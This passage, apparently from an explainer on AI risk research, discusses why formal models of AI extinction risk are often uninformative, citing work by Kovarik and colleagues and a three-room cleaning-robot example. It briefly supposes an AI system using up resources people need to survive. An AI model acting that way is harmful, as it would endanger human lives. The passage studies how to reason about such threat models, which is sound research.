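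One approach is to find the features of the world that an argument depends on. A model without those features can't show whether the argument works. Suppose someone argues that an AI system would use up resources that people need to survive. A model can test this only if it includes people who need resources and a system that can take them. The model of the cleaning robot with three rooms includes neither. The robot can earn a low true reward, but nobody in the model can die, so the absence of deaths is no evidence against the argument.

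A model can also be uninformative in the other direction. If its only outcomes are perfect success and extinction, any small error in the goal leads to extinction because the modeler left out every outcome in between.

Including the right features is necessary for an informative model but not sufficient, since the model may still be inaccurate. Kovarik and colleagues find that each feature makes the model considerably more complicated, and a model with all of them may be too complex to analyze. They raise the possibility that current scientific methods can't detect the danger even if it is real. If so, the lack of a convincing formal model is weak evidence about extinction either way. People would have to judge the risk from less direct evidence, such as how existing systems behave as they become more capable.
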